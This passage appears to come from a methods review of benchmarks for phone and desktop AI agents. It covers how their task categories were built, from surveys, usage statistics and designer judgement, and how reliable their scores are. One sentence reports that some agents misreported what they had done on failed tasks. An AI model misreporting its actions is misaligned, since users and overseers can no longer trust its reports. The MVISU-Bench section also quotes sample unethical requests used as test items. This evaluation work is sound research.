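where *X* is the number of tasks with a label in that tier and *Y* is the number of those tasks that the agent completed. GPT-5.1's 33% for advanced action, for instance, fits five successes in 15 tasks.

Average accuracy across the nine agents falls from about 17% in the basic tier to 10% in the advanced tier for perception, and from 19% to 10% for memory. It falls less for decision (18% to 13%) and understanding (16% to 13%), and rises for action (15% to 17%). Gong and colleagues write that the drop across "essentially all dimensions" strongly validates their taxonomy of capability labels.

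The results support the order of difficulty for perception and memory, and more weakly for decision and understanding. They don't support it for action, where six of the nine agents did better in the advanced tier, although that tier has only about 15 tasks, so the rise may be chance. The comparison for action also covers only levels 2 and 3, because there are no action tasks at levels 1 or 4.

These scores don't show whether the ten categories describe what users need, because the accuracy formula doesn't use the categories. If the category names were shuffled among the 149 tasks, every capability figure would stay the same. Tasks that no phone owner would request could produce the same decline, as long as the designers could tell which tasks were hard.

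The formula also doesn't identify the cause of a failure. Each task is labeled for every capability, so one failure lowers several figures at once. For example, in one task the agent must copy certain incoming text messages into a note. Its memory label is level 3 because the agent has to keep track of several messages. If the agent fails because it never notices a message arriving, the failure still lowers the figure for advanced memory. Finding the cause in such cases requires examining the runs themselves, as OSWorld 2.0 does.

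This matters for the paper's conclusion that memory is the "absolute bottleneck". GPT-5.1 showed no drop between the memory tiers, scoring 27% in both. The test setup also limits the information available to the planners, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.1. At each step, the planner receives the current screenshot and summaries of earlier steps, preferably under 100 words each. If a summary leaves out a price, the planner can't retrieve it from the earlier screenshot. A low memory score may therefore reflect poor summaries written under a word limit as well as a weakness in the model.

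Level 4 of the understanding labels combines vague instructions with at least some conflicts, such as the request for a black theme. Agents complete vague tasks more than four times as often as conflict tasks, so averaging the two hides a difference that is visible in the scores by task category.

### Task axes made by experts

Agrawal, Schoop and colleagues at Apple produced a similar set of labels in *UINavBench* (2025). They asked outside specialists in human–computer interaction, digital agents, robotics and AI safety to help create a taxonomy for 116 tasks in 36 iPhone apps. Its axes include how hard the screen is to interpret, how complicated the gestures are, how many steps and apps a task involves, and whether the agent must remember something it saw earlier. These axes overlap with Gong's perception, action and memory. UINavBench also separates memory from knowledge, such as familiarity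 with an app's unusual design or common sense about the world.

Two teams arrived at similar axes, which is mild evidence that these are sensible ways to describe a task's demands. Experts are well placed to judge such demands, even if they don't know how often people want to do the task. For example, a specialist can say that resizing a picture with two fingers is harder than tapping a button.

UINavBench also groups tasks by "task intent", with categories for navigation, search, assistance and data entry. Agrawal and colleagues derived these by open coding, which means they read through their own finished set of tasks and grouped them as patterns emerged. The categories therefore summarise what the designers wrote. Their names can also be misleading, since "assistance" in UINavBench means manipulating content or controls for the user, unlike function assistance in VenusBench-Mobile.

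UINavBench covers some of the everyday services that VenusBench-Mobile lacks, including Amazon, Starbucks, TikTok and LinkedIn. Agrawal and colleagues could include them because they check success from what is on the screen, using fixed rules or a model judge, so they don't need access to an app's database. They still excluded tasks that involve payment. They revised each task's checks until the results matched human judgment on five recorded runs. This is more comparison with human judgment than Gong and colleagues report, but the agreement is on the same runs used to adjust the checks, so it doesn't show how accurate the checks would be on new runs.

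In October 2026, Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues reported in *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* that Gemini-3.1-Pro and a much smaller agent they had trained on iPhone apps both scored 32.4% on UINavBench. The best agent in the original UINavBench paper scored 40%. The two results may not be comparable, because the scores of all the agents Duan and colleagues ran fit a set of 102 tasks better than the full 116.

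### Succeeding in all five versions

In the stability test, an agent passes a task only by completing all five versions of it. Gemini-3-Pro passed the most, three of the 20 tasks (15%). GPT-5.1 and UI-Venus-7B passed one task each, and the other six agents passed none.

Gong and colleagues call this extreme brittleness, but the measure reflects ability as well as consistency. An agent that failed every version of every task would be perfectly consistent and score zero. The rate also can't exceed the agent's score on the version it did worst on. UI-Venus-72B completed only one task on the tablet, so it could have passed at most one task in every version.

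Gemini-3-Pro completed between five and seven tasks in each version, so at most five could be stable, and three were. If its successes had been random, with a 30% chance on every task, it would have passed all five versions of about one task in 400 (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024). Its successes were evidently concentrated on tasks it could do under most conditions.

An agent's results can also vary between runs of the same task. An agent with a 70% chance of completing a task on any attempt would succeed five times in a row only about 17% of the time, even if the task stayed the same. The paper doesn't describe a comparison in which agents repeat the original version five times, so its results can't separate the effect of dark mode or a translation from this variation.

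GPT-5.1 completed eight tasks in English but three in Chinese, while Gemini-3-Pro completed seven in both. Gong and colleagues write that the tablet caused the largest drops across all models, but in the individual scores, GPT-5.1 did worst in Chinese and Gemini-3-Pro did worst with the reworded instructions.

Few users would meet all five versions, because most people don't alternate between two languages and two devices. But the same person may word the same request differently each week, so a test of reliability for individual users would give more weight to rewording and plain repetition.

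### Small categories and close rankings

Multi-round interaction has ten tasks, and Gemini-3-Pro completed two. If those ten were a random sample from a large pool of similar tasks, its success rate on the whole pool could be very different from 20%. The Wilson score interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a range of plausible values. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, its two ends are

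[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Putting in *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 10 gives a range of about 6% to 51%. The same calculation for an agent that completed none of the ten gives 0% to 28%. The ranges overlap a great deal, so these ten tasks can't establish that Gemini-3-Pro is better at multi-round requests than the agents that scored zero. With all 149 tasks, its range is much narrower, at roughly 30% to 45%.

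Even these ranges understate the uncertainty. They account for chance in sampling tasks from a pool, but the designers wrote the tasks by hand, and no one has defined a pool of real multi-round requests to sample from.

The choice of categories can also decide which agent scores higher. Overall, UI-Venus-72B completed 23 tasks and MAI-UI-8B completed 19. On the 70 tasks in the four categories that concern the form of the request (function assistance, conflict, vague instructions and multi-round interaction), MAI-UI-8B completed nine and UI-Venus-72B eight. UI-Venus-72B's overall lead comes from hard browsing and noise resistance, where it completed four and three more tasks respectively. If each of the nine categories counted equally, the two agents would score almost the same, at 13.0% and 12.9%.

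MAI-UI-8B's lead of one task in 70 is no evidence that it handles imperfect requests better, and UI-Venus-72B's lead of four in 149 is weak evidence that it is better overall. Someone choosing between them would need to know how often users give vague instructions and how often they want long searches. Gemini-3-Pro's lead over GPT-5.1 depends less on how common each kind of task is. Gemini-3-Pro completed 24 of the 70 request-form tasks to GPT-5.1's 17, and 31 of the remaining 79 to GPT-5.1's 23.

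## MVISU-Bench: categories drawn from a questionnaire

Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public what they wanted from a phone agent and built the categories of *MVISU-Bench* on the answers. *VenusBench-Mobile* doesn't report doing this. MVISU-Bench has 404 tasks in 137 apps, about half in Chinese and half in English. Its name stands for its five categories of instructions: multi-app, vague, interactive, single-app and unethical.

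### The questionnaire

For two weeks, the team handed out a ten-question form in crowded places such as universities, stations and shopping malls. It received nearly 3,000 responses and kept the 2,200 that were complete. About 59% of participants had used a "mobile agent" product, and over 70% said they were dissatisfied, mainly because the agents were slow or could do too little.

The form asked separately about voice assistants such as Siri and about assistants that operate apps on their own, and it is unclear which question the 59% comes from. This matters because someone who has only used Siri to set timers has to imagine what a computer-use agent would be good for.

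GPT-4o sorted the participants' expectations into five groups, and three senior researchers checked the result. Multi-app tasks received 25%, vague instructions 20%, interactive and single-app tasks 17% each, and unethical instructions 16%. These shares add up to 95%, and Huang and colleagues don't explain the remaining 5%. Their introduction also swaps two figures, giving 16% for single-app tasks and 17% for unethical instructions. More importantly, they don't say whether these are percentages of people or of expectations, which could differ because one person could have had several expectations.

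The categories may owe as much to the form as to the people who filled it in. The paper's appendix prints four of the ten questions, including the one about which capabilities people most expected. Participants could tick several of five options or add their own:

- handling abstract instructions, such as "arrange a romantic dinner"
- carrying out several steps, such as booking a ticket, choosing a seat and paying
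- working across apps
- protecting privacy in tasks such as logging in
- responding quickly in an emergency

Three of these options closely resemble the vague, multi-app and interactive categories, so the team had much of its taxonomy in mind before it saw any answers. Huang and colleagues say they sorted ideas that participants proposed, and 78% of participants left written comments. But people who have just read a list of options are likely to write something similar. Emergency help was an option on the form but has no category of its own, and no figure shows how many people ticked it.

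### From 2,000 instructions to 404 tasks

GPT-4o also wrote most of the tasks. Each prompt contained the rules for one category and a request for ten instructions in English and ten in Chinese.

| Category | Main rule for the instruction | Example from the benchmark | Share in survey | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-app | Name at least two apps | "Watch a cooking tutorial on YouTube and order the ingredients from Uber Eats." | 25% | 118 (29%) |
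| Vague | Name no app and leave the aim open | "I want to eat." | 20% | 72 (18%) |
| Interactive | Require personal information | "Login to YouTube." | 17% | 68 (17%) |
| Single-app | Name exactly one app | "Order a ride to Times Square on Uber." | 17% | 75 (19%) |
| Unethical | Ask for something offensive or harmful | "Search for test cheating tools in the Walmart." | 16% | 71 (18%) |

The first round produced about 2,000 instructions. An automatic filter removed duplicates, illogical or dangerous requests, and tasks for iPhone-only apps, which left about 500. The team did not require vague instructions to be logical or feasible, and relaxed the safety rule for unethical ones. Five annotators then removed non-existent and obscure apps, reduced the number of instructions for apps that appeared too often, and carried out the remaining instructions by hand, except the vague and unethical ones.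 GPT-4o's safeguards had limited the number of unethical instructions, so the annotators wrote more themselves.

The annotators also adjusted the mix of tasks to match the survey, bringing each category's share to within about four percentage points of its survey share. VenusBench-Mobile has no comparable basis for its proportions. However, the survey shares reflect what people said they expected, and nobody knows how closely that resembles what they would ask for.

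The wording of the tasks is less closely tied to the survey than the categories are. Huang and colleagues write that they generated instructions "from the user questionnaires", but their published prompts contain only rules, example requests and, for some categories, a list of app types to cover, with no place for participants' answers. As far as the prompts show, GPT-4o wrote the requests, using the survey only for the categories and their proportions. The annotators checked that people could carry out the tasks, but the team doesn't report asking anyone whether they would want to do them.

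A clear strength of MVISU-Bench is its range of apps, which includes Uber, Amazon, Airbnb and TikTok. The benchmark therefore covers shopping, travel and social media, which VenusBench-Mobile leaves out. The drawback is that these are live apps whose contents change, and Huang and colleagues judged success by reviewing a log of each run instead of checking a database.

Like VenusBench-Mobile's list, the five categories mix several kinds of distinction. Two are based on the number of apps, one on how the user asks, one on what information the task requires, and one on whether the agent should do the task at all. The English tasks include three ride requests: "Order a ride to Times Square on Uber" (single-app), "Log in to Uber and order a car to Louvre Museum" (interactive) and "Order a car" (vague). If the phone's owner were logged out of Uber, the single-app task would also need a password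 and would fit the interactive category just as well.

### "Interactive" mostly means logging in

The category uses "interactive" differently from ordinary speech, where the word suggests a conversation. Of its 36 English tasks, 18 require the agent to log in to something, five to add or update an address, and five to create an account or edit personal details. In most of the remaining eight, the agent has to create something new, such as a playlist or a label, without being given a name for it.

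An agent passes an interactive task if it contacts the user when a screen calls for the user's input. Huang and colleagues tested six models in each of three agent frameworks, the software that lets a model operate a phone. All 18 combinations failed all 68 interactive tasks, while people completed nearly all of them. The frameworks probably explain this uniform failure more than the models' judgement does. Huang and colleagues had to build interfaces through which an agent could reach the user, and an agent without one cannot pass.

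Those interfaces belong to Aider, a helper that the team added to the best combination of model and framework, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Mobile-Agent-V2. Aider is a small image-reading model trained on 1,000 examples. It uses the instruction and the current screen to check whether the request is unethical, the screen needs personal information, the instruction is ambiguous, or the agent could use a hint. It can then stop the run, consult the user or give the hint. The numbers of completed tasks below are calculated from the published percentages.

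| Category | Tasks | Best agent alone | With Aider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-app | 118 | 42 | 51 |
| Vague | 72 | 60 | 62 |
| Interactive | 68 | 0 | 20 |
| Single-app | 75 | 50 | 60 |
| Unethical | 71 | 31 | 69 |
| All tasks | 404 | 183 (45%) | 262 (65%) |

Of the 79 additional successes, 58 are in the unethical and interactive categories, partly because Aider's labels repeat the benchmark's own categories and the team trained it to recognise them. An untrained copy of the same small model in the same role raised the total to 210, so about a third of the gain came without that training.

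Aider's ability to ask about unclear requests made almost no difference to the vague tasks, because the agent already completed 83% of them. The agent did better on these than on single-app tasks that named the app and the goal. Many of the vague requests are easy to satisfy. Almost any video will do for "I want to watch video", and "How's the weather in Berlin today?" is vague only in that it doesn't name a weather app. VenusBench-Mobile's vague tasks, on which agents averaged 24%, usually require the agent to work out a particular outcome. A score for "vague instructions" means little unless readers know how much the instructions leave out, which is why a later benchmark, AmbiBench, divides vagueness into levels.

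### Who would wish for an unethical task?

None of the printed options mentions unethical requests, so it is unclear how 16% of expectations came under that heading. Some participants may have wanted help finding pirated films or video game cheats, both of which appear among the tasks. Others may have wanted an agent that refuses harmful requests, and the researchers may have written such requests to test for this. Huang and colleagues say the category highlights a need for agents to follow human values, which fits the second explanation better.

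Both wishes lead to the same tasks, but they are very different findings about users. If participants were asking for safety, the 16% measures how many of them worry about misuse, not how often agents would receive harmful requests. Such requests could do enough harm to justify including them even if they are rare, but that does not justify making them 18% of an average that is supposed to follow users' expectations.

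The scoring of this category is also odd because an agent succeeds if it exits immediately after "a single attack step", so a run that breaks down early may pass as a refusal. The smallest model in the study completed no tasks in the other four categories but passed 11% to 33% of the unethical ones, depending on the framework and language. Stopping isn't always the right response, either. One task asks for a search on how to commit suicide, and a person who typed that would need help.

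The category's boundaries are also unclear. It includes a request to look into getting rich at casinos, which is unwise but legal in many places. Three researchers checked GPT-4o's sorting of the survey answers, but Huang and colleagues report no figure for labelling agreement. Checking proposed labels is also a less strict test than having three people label the same answer independently, because a reviewer may accept a reasonable label without considering the alternatives.

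### What people expect and what they would do

A questionnaire, like designers' judgement, can identify needs that people haven't yet brought to an agent. If many participants want an agent to take an address from a chat and open it in a map, they have a real need even if no product has ever met it. The survey is therefore better evidence than the designers' judgement alone, at least for the multi-app category.

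Still, what people expect to do with an agent is a poor guide to how often they will do it. Someone may first think of having an agent book a whole trip, then use it mostly to send messages and set alarms. When a form asks what capabilities an assistant should have, impressive tasks come to mind easily, and small daily ones may not seem worth writing down.

With 2,200 participants, chance would typically move a 25% share by no more than two percentage points. The selection of participants matters more. Eighty-seven percent were under 35, and recruiting at universities, stations and shopping malls reaches many young city-dwellers but few people who are housebound or live far from a town. Older people might care more about having an app explained to them, a need that has no category in MVISU-Bench.

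The paper also describes only one survey for the tasks in both languages. Some of the English tasks look like requests from Chinese users, such as sending a friend a "red packet" (a gift of money) through the Chinese messaging app WeChat. The survey is therefore weak evidence that the English tasks reflect what English speakers want.

### Comparing scores with satisfaction

Research on chatbots offers a stronger way to use a questionnaire. In February 2024, Wang, Mo and colleagues, in *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, asked people to share real conversations they had had with chatbots. The study had 712 participants from 23 countries and produced 1,846 usable cases from 15 chatbot services. Participants also stated the purpose of each conversation, either by choosing one of six that the team had adapted from earlier research or by writing in another.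 The six were factual questions, professional problems, help with text, advice, creative ideas and leisure.

No participant proposed a valid seventh purpose, which is some evidence that the list is complete, although people filling in a form may prefer a ready-made answer. The method also avoids guessing at someone else's purpose, which Broder found difficult with search queries. But different people may still use the labels differently. One case filed under creativity asks for an explanation of photosynthesis for a nine-year-old, which another person might have called a factual question.

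The shares are less informative because the form asked each person for five to ten distinct cases. Factual questions make up 31% of the cases and help with text only 7%, but someone who used a chatbot every day to polish emails and once to plan a holiday might have reported one case of each.

Wang, Mo and colleagues then tested whether their scores agreed with users' experience. They ran ten models on 1,024 of the cases, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. In addition, 420 participants rated their satisfaction with chatbots for each of the six purposes. Across the purposes, average score and average satisfaction had a correlation of 0.95. Both were lower for advice, creative ideas and leisure. GPT-4o, the best of the ten models, averaged 8.49 on factual questions and 7.65 on leisure.

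That correlation rests on only six points, one for each purpose. A standard approximation for the 95% range of a correlation *r* calculated from *n* points is

tanh(artanh(*r*) ± 1.96/√(*n* − 3))

With *r* = 0.95 and *n* = 6, this gives a range of about 0.60 to 0.99. The relationship is probably real, but its strength is uncertain. The two averages also describe different things, since the scores come from ten models and most participants had mainly used ChatGPT. In another check, five people compared pairs of answers to 400 questions, and the resulting ratings of the ten models correlated at 0.94 with the benchmark scores. This supports the ranking of the models but doesn't test the categories.

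MVISU-Bench could have tried something similar by asking the roughly 1,300 participants who had used some kind of mobile agent how satisfied they were with it on each type of task. The questionnaire already asked them what they were dissatisfied with.

### The nearest equivalents for computer use

No computer-use benchmark appears to have compared its scores with real users' satisfaction, category by category. The closest work is *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a platform where people set agents their own tasks. A user prepares a cloud computer and types a request, and two anonymous agents attempt it on identical machines. The user then watches both recordings, votes for the better agent and marks whether each one succeeded. The published ranking of 12 agents uses 2,201 votes from 1,058 people.

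The votes sometimes disagree with established benchmarks. UI-TARS-1.5, an agent from ByteDance, ranks above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OSWorld but below it among users. Wang, Wang and colleagues call such reversals "striking", which is a little strong for OSWorld, since the first and last of the five agents they compare are the same in both rankings. More usefully, they split 1,000 user tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's. The agents ranked differently in the two groups, and UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the tasks that resembled OSWorld's. The mix of tasks in a benchmark can therefore affect which agent looks best to users.

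Votes also reflect things that a success check misses, such as whether an agent asked a sensible question or recovered from a mistake. But a vote shows only which agent did better, and an agent can win by failing less badly. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study of web agents, has the same limit. It collected 109 tasks and votes from 98 paid participants, who were instructed to avoid anything a chatbot could answer without browsing. That would exclude many requests for function assistance.

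*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured satisfaction as well as task completion, but with simulated users. A simulated user is a language model that receives a goal and some facts and answers the agent's questions in place of a person. Here it also received a profile, such as that of a retired person with a modest income, reworded an existing task to fit that profile, and rated the outcome from 1 to 5. A completed task can evidently still fall short of what the user asked for. Agents fully completed 646 of the reworded requests, but only 62.7% of those earned the top rating, compared with 84.1% when the simulated user passed on the original wording.

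Li and colleagues also publish averages for 11 subject areas, which allow a rough version of the chatbot comparison. For the original wording, completion and satisfaction have a correlation of only about 0.27 across the areas. With just 11 points, the uncertainty range is roughly −0.4 to 0.75, so the true relationship could be fairly strong or absent. Agents met 48% of the requirements in productivity tasks and received an average rating of 4.49, while in community tasks they met 84% and received 3.36.

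Ratings by language models need particular caution. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), simulated users rated their own satisfaction on three scales from 0 to 2, and the average was over 1.9 on each. The ratings in PersonaCUABench are much less favorable, but Li and colleagues still warn that they can't replace feedback from real people.

Another reason for the weak match may also apply to human users. The result of a computer-use task may be on a page the user hasn't opened, whereas a chatbot's answer is in full view. When the agent reported back, simulated users believed that 56% of the failed action tasks, such as sending an email or booking a stay, were done. After they saw what had changed on the site, the figure fell to 27%. In some of these "failures", the agent had done what the user asked, which was to write a draft, but the success check required the draft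 to be sent. In others, the agent had misreported what it did. A study that asks people how satisfied they are with a computer-use agent would therefore need to let them inspect the result first.

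## OS-MAP: categories drawn from usage statistics

Usage statistics record what people do on their devices, whereas a questionnaire depends on what they remember or imagine. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used such statistics to organise *OS-MAP*, a desktop benchmark of 416 tasks in 15 applications on Ubuntu. They objected that earlier designers had organised tasks around applications instead of everyday computer use. They instead used a "demand hierarchy" with 6 domains (work, study, life services, entertainment, creative production and system management), 18 sub-needs and 45 scenarios.

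### From phone apps to desktop scenarios

The hierarchy starts from Sensor Tower's *State of Mobile 2025* (2025), an industry report with estimates of phone app downloads, spending and time spent. Chen and colleagues removed categories they considered phone-specific, such as payments, and added ones that matter on desktops, such as office work. They then created scenarios by matching the app subcategories with activities listed in an OECD database. The OECD's *Statistical Annex* (2024) describes 106 indicators on individuals and households in this database, on topics including internet activities, online shopping and digital skills. Finally, the team devised tasks for the scenarios with help from language models and had experts review the tasks.

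These sources are good evidence that the broad activities are common. They are much less useful for deciding how much weight to give each one, because Sensor Tower ranks app types in three ways and the rankings differ.

| Type of app | Rank by downloads | Rank by revenue | Rank by hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Web browsers | not in top 20 | not in top 20 | 3 |
| Customisation, including wallpapers | 4 | not in top 20 | 9 |
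| Email | not in top 20 | not in top 20 | 13 |
| Dating | 19 | 3 | 19 |
| Digital wallets and payments | 10 | not in top 20 | 20 |
| Photo editing | 6 | 8 | not in top 20 |

Browsers and email probably rank low by downloads because most phones come with them. Chen and colleagues don't specify which ranking they used, though their phrase "mobile usage statistics" suggests one based on hours of use.

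None of the three measures counts the tasks people would delegate to an agent. People spent 4.2 trillion hours in apps in 2024, nearly 2.4 trillion of them on social media, but few would want an agent to scroll through videos for them. Paying a bill takes only a minute, but many people would gladly delegate it. Measuring how often people delegate each activity requires records of requests to agents, such as the logs of the Comet browser.

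OS-MAP doesn't report using any of these figures to decide how many tasks each scenario gets. Annotators looked for scenarios with too few tasks and wrote more for them, which improves coverage but doesn't make the benchmark representative.

Chen and colleagues also don't explain why they began with phones. Office work is one of the most obvious uses of a desktop computer, but they had to add it themselves, so its place in the hierarchy rests on their judgement. Removing payments is also questionable. Tapping a phone at a shop counter is specific to phones, but the OECD found that 66% of internet users in its member countries banked online in 2018, often through websites as well as apps. Like the rest of the OECD data, this figure shows how many people do something but not how often.

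Usage rankings can also change quickly. AI chatbots ranked 17th by hours in the report that Chen and colleagues used. According to 9to5Mac, AI assistants had risen to tenth in Sensor Tower's next annual report, after growing 426% in a year.

### How one task came about

Chen and colleagues describe how they made one task. They reviewed their existing tasks and noticed a shortage of difficult ones in office work, especially ones that combined email, to-do lists and other tools. They then wrote a task in which the agent reads a to-do item, downloads several documents from a website, translates them with Google Translate and emails them to a colleague. Sensor Tower's ranking by hours shows that email is a common activity, but the team didn't start from that ranking when it designed the task.

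The team chose the OECD's *How's Life* reports as the documents. The annotators worked out how the to-do app and the email program Thunderbird store their data, so that the setup could include the to-do item and a draft email with no recipient or attachment. When they tried the task themselves, the downloads were slow and they hit limits on translation length and attachment size, so they cut the number of reports from six to one. The success check compares the email delivered to the colleague's mailbox on a local server with a correct copy. Two other annotators then tested the task.

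The statistics can justify having a scenario about email, but they aren't evidence that anyone wants a particular email task done. The annotators had to judge that themselves. Reviewers checked every task for authenticity and representativeness, but Chen and colleagues don't report how often the reviewers agreed or mention asking anyone outside the team.

### Tasks that need real accounts

OS-MAP excludes tasks that depend on real accounts or have effects elsewhere on the network. Chen and colleagues explain that other researchers must be able to run the benchmark and reproduce the results, which is difficult when a task is tied to someone's account or personalised content. They acknowledge that the exclusion leaves out many real situations.

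The rule most affects social media and messaging, which take up most of the hours in Sensor Tower's data, because people use them through personal accounts. The team partly worked around this by using services it could control. In one task, the agent finds a meeting time in a group on Rocket.Chat, a workplace chat program that the team filled with invented users and messages, and adds the meeting to a calendar. In another, the agent checks the user's balance in a budgeting program, adds a suitable item to an online shopping cart and records the expense. The second task restores something close to a payment, although no money changes hands.

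### Most of the tasks came from OSWorld

According to a table in the paper, 255 of the 416 tasks (61%) came from OSWorld and the team wrote the other 161. Elsewhere, the paper gives these counts as 296 and 138, which total 434, and the single-app and multi-app counts total 437. The table's split is probably right, because the appendix also gives 255 and the counts for the automation levels total 416.

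OSWorld's designers chose their applications first, and Chen and colleagues later sorted the resulting tasks into OS-MAP's categories of need. This sorting can show that the hierarchy has a place for the tasks, but not that they fairly represent what people need in each scenario, because nobody chose them for that purpose. The team wrote new tasks for scenarios that OSWorld didn't cover. The 161 new tasks therefore fit the description of tasks derived from needs much better than the other 255 do.

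The relabelled tasks may still be closer to what real users want, since many of them came from forum questions. The task involving the OECD report was written to fill a gap in the benchmark.

Chen and colleagues left out 114 of OSWorld's 369 tasks for three reasons. Some were near-repeats, such as spreadsheet tasks that followed a template, and one or two examples seemed enough. Others tested fine details of a single program, such as combinations of font size and line spacing. The rest were tasks that OSWorld's designers had marked as infeasible, which the team considered too ambiguous or open-ended to score. These reasons are sensible if the aim is to measure an agent's abilities, but people may well spend a lot of time on repetitive spreadsheets and fiddly formatting, and the infeasible tasks came from real requests.

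OS-MAP appeared a few days before Xie and colleagues released their July 2025 revision of OSWorld, so its copies of OSWorld tasks predate the repairs in that revision. OS-MAP's own reviewers may have caught some of the same faults.

### Five levels of automation

The demand hierarchy sorts tasks by topic. OS-MAP's second set of categories describes how the user and the agent divide the work. Chen and colleagues modelled it on the SAE levels, a standard scale for self-driving cars, and illustrate it with a user who wants a new desktop wallpaper every day. In the table, the level 4 example condenses one of the benchmark's instructions, and the others are hypothetical.

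| Level | User's part | Agent's part | Wallpaper example | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reactive executor | Plans every step | Carries out single operations | "Right-click the desktop and choose Change Background." | 25 |
| 2. Deterministic planner | Sets the goal and steps in after a failure | Plans and acts in predictable conditions | "Make mountain.jpg my wallpaper." | 234 |
| 3. Adaptive agent | Sets the goal and needn't watch | Copes with surprises | The same request, but the file has moved | 115 |
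| 4. Global conductor | Sets the goal and checks the outcome | Coordinates a long job across several programs | Download five wallpapers, set today's and schedule a daily change | 42 |
| 5. Proactive companion | Gives no instruction | Anticipates the need | The agent notices a daily habit and takes it over | 0 |

In the level 4 wallpaper task, the user does more of the planning than the definition suggests. The full instruction specifies the country edition of Bing's wallpapers, the resolution, the folder, the file names and the time of the daily change. It also points the agent to a script on the desktop that needs only one edit. Chen and colleagues include details like these because the success check depends on them. Another level 4 task fits the definition better. The user wants to cite an article in a course paper but can't remember which one, and the agent must find it in the reference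 manager Zotero.

The benchmark also doesn't test the division of labour directly, so in practice its levels are mainly a scale of difficulty. An agent can hand control to a simulated user only when it needs Google login details filled in, and its standing instructions forbid it to ask questions. At level 2, the user is supposed to step in after a failure, but no one does.

Chen and colleagues combine the five levels with three degrees of breadth in a matrix. A narrow agent can handle one scenario, such as managing a calendar. A domain-level agent can handle several in the same domain, such as editing documents, emailing and scheduling at work. A general agent can do this in most or all of the six domains. They found no agent that belonged in the most valuable corner of the matrix, which is for agents that need little supervision and can do almost anything. They positioned commercial products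 such as Siri and GitHub Copilot using companies' descriptions, public discussion and their own experience, and they call all the positions approximate.

Chen and colleagues report success rates along only one side of this matrix, by level but not by domain or scenario. An agent could do well on study tasks and badly on entertainment tasks without the published results showing it. The results therefore provide no evidence on whether the demand categories separate different kinds of failure.

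### The 2025 scores

The table shows results for people and for three of the ten agents that Chen and colleagues tested. GUI-Actor-7B is a small model that located items on the screen while GPT-4o did the planning.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Actor-7B with GPT-4o | 40.0% | 15.1% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 48.0% | 14.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 11.4% |
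| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 8.0% | 10.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 7.5% |
| People | 96.0% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 59.5% | 71.9% |

People's scores fall from each level to the next, which supports the order of difficulty. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the only agent to complete any of the 42 level 4 tasks, and it completed one. Three of the ten agents did better at level 2 than at level 1, where the user dictates the steps. Chen and colleagues observed that proprietary models often used shortcuts, such as typing a web address, instead of clicking through the interface. They attribute about 15% of failures to agents not following instructions, for example by issuing commands the test setup didn't allow.

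These scores are now mainly of historical interest. No later results on OS-MAP appear to be public, but most of its tasks come from OSWorld, and newer agents have been tested on the repaired version of that benchmark. StepFun's *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) lists scores on it of 24.0% for a version of UI-TARS-72B and 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released a few months after OS-MAP. Current agents would almost certainly score far above 11% on OS-MAP.

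### AndroidDaily: weighting by popularity

StepFun, a Chinese AI company, used the same report to introduce *AndroidDaily*, a phone benchmark that it says is based on real-world usage. The company wanted to cover popular Chinese apps, which earlier benchmarks had neglected. OS-MAP's sources wouldn't have helped much, because Sensor Tower leaves out China's third-party Android stores and the OECD's database doesn't include China.

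StepFun chose apps using "usage frequency data and download statistics", but it doesn't name the source or publish the figures. It divided 235 tasks among five scenarios: transportation (33%), shopping (26%), social media (18%), entertainment (16%) and local services (7%). These shares differ greatly from Sensor Tower's worldwide hours, more than half of which went to social media. They may still be reasonable, since people are more likely to want an agent to book a taxi than to browse a feed, but StepFun provides no data on what people would delegate.

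StepFun also labelled how ambiguous each instruction was. Its agent Step-GUI-8B completed 61.5% of the highly ambiguous tasks but 54.1% of the least ambiguous ones. StepFun attributes the difference to the agent's skill at interpreting incomplete instructions. A simpler explanation is that a vague request often has a wider range of acceptable outcomes, as many of MVISU-Bench's vague tasks do.

Five months later, Sui, Huang and colleagues (2026) presented a larger version in *AndroidDaily*, with 350 tasks in 94 commercial apps chosen from download rankings and public figures on active users. They gave more tasks to apps that people use more often, to focus testing where it matters most. This is a more deliberate attempt to match real behaviour than OS-MAP's gap-filling.

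However, AndroidDaily weights apps rather than needs. Sui and colleagues chose the apps well, but they chose them first and then wrote tasks for each app's main functions and common uses. They also don't publish the usage figures behind the weights. The video editor CapCut has the most tasks (31), followed by the photo editor Meitu and the social apps Douyin and rednote (30 each). Editing apps do well in Sensor Tower's worldwide download ranking but don't reach the top 20 by hours of use. Usage in China may differ, but weighting by hours could easily have given editing apps fewer tasks.

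Sui and colleagues also replaced the five scenarios with three groups based on what the agent has to do: information and decisions (49% of tasks), creation and communication (28%), and execution and operations (22%). Within half a year, designers had based two quite different sets of categories on everyday phone use, which evidently leaves them a lot of freedom.

Success rates differ across the new groups for some agents but not for others. Gemini 3 Flash, the best agent tested, completed 62.0% of all tasks and between 59% and 64% in each group. Its score varied more with complexity, falling from 69.4% on tasks with at most two constraints to 58.0% on tasks with three or more. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, a model trained specifically to operate interfaces, completed 29.7% of information tasks but only 9.3% of creation tasks.

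AndroidDaily includes the account-based services that OS-MAP leaves out, but running it takes much more effort. Agents operate real phones with research accounts, and a person watches every run, which can last up to 40 minutes. Scripts can't read the apps' internal data, so a model judge compares the sequence of screenshots with each task's written guidelines, which cover what the agent must do, how good its output must be and what it must avoid. The judge's verdicts matched carefully reviewed human labels in 87.4% of 879 runs, but only 72–73% of 100 runs chosen for being visually ambiguous.

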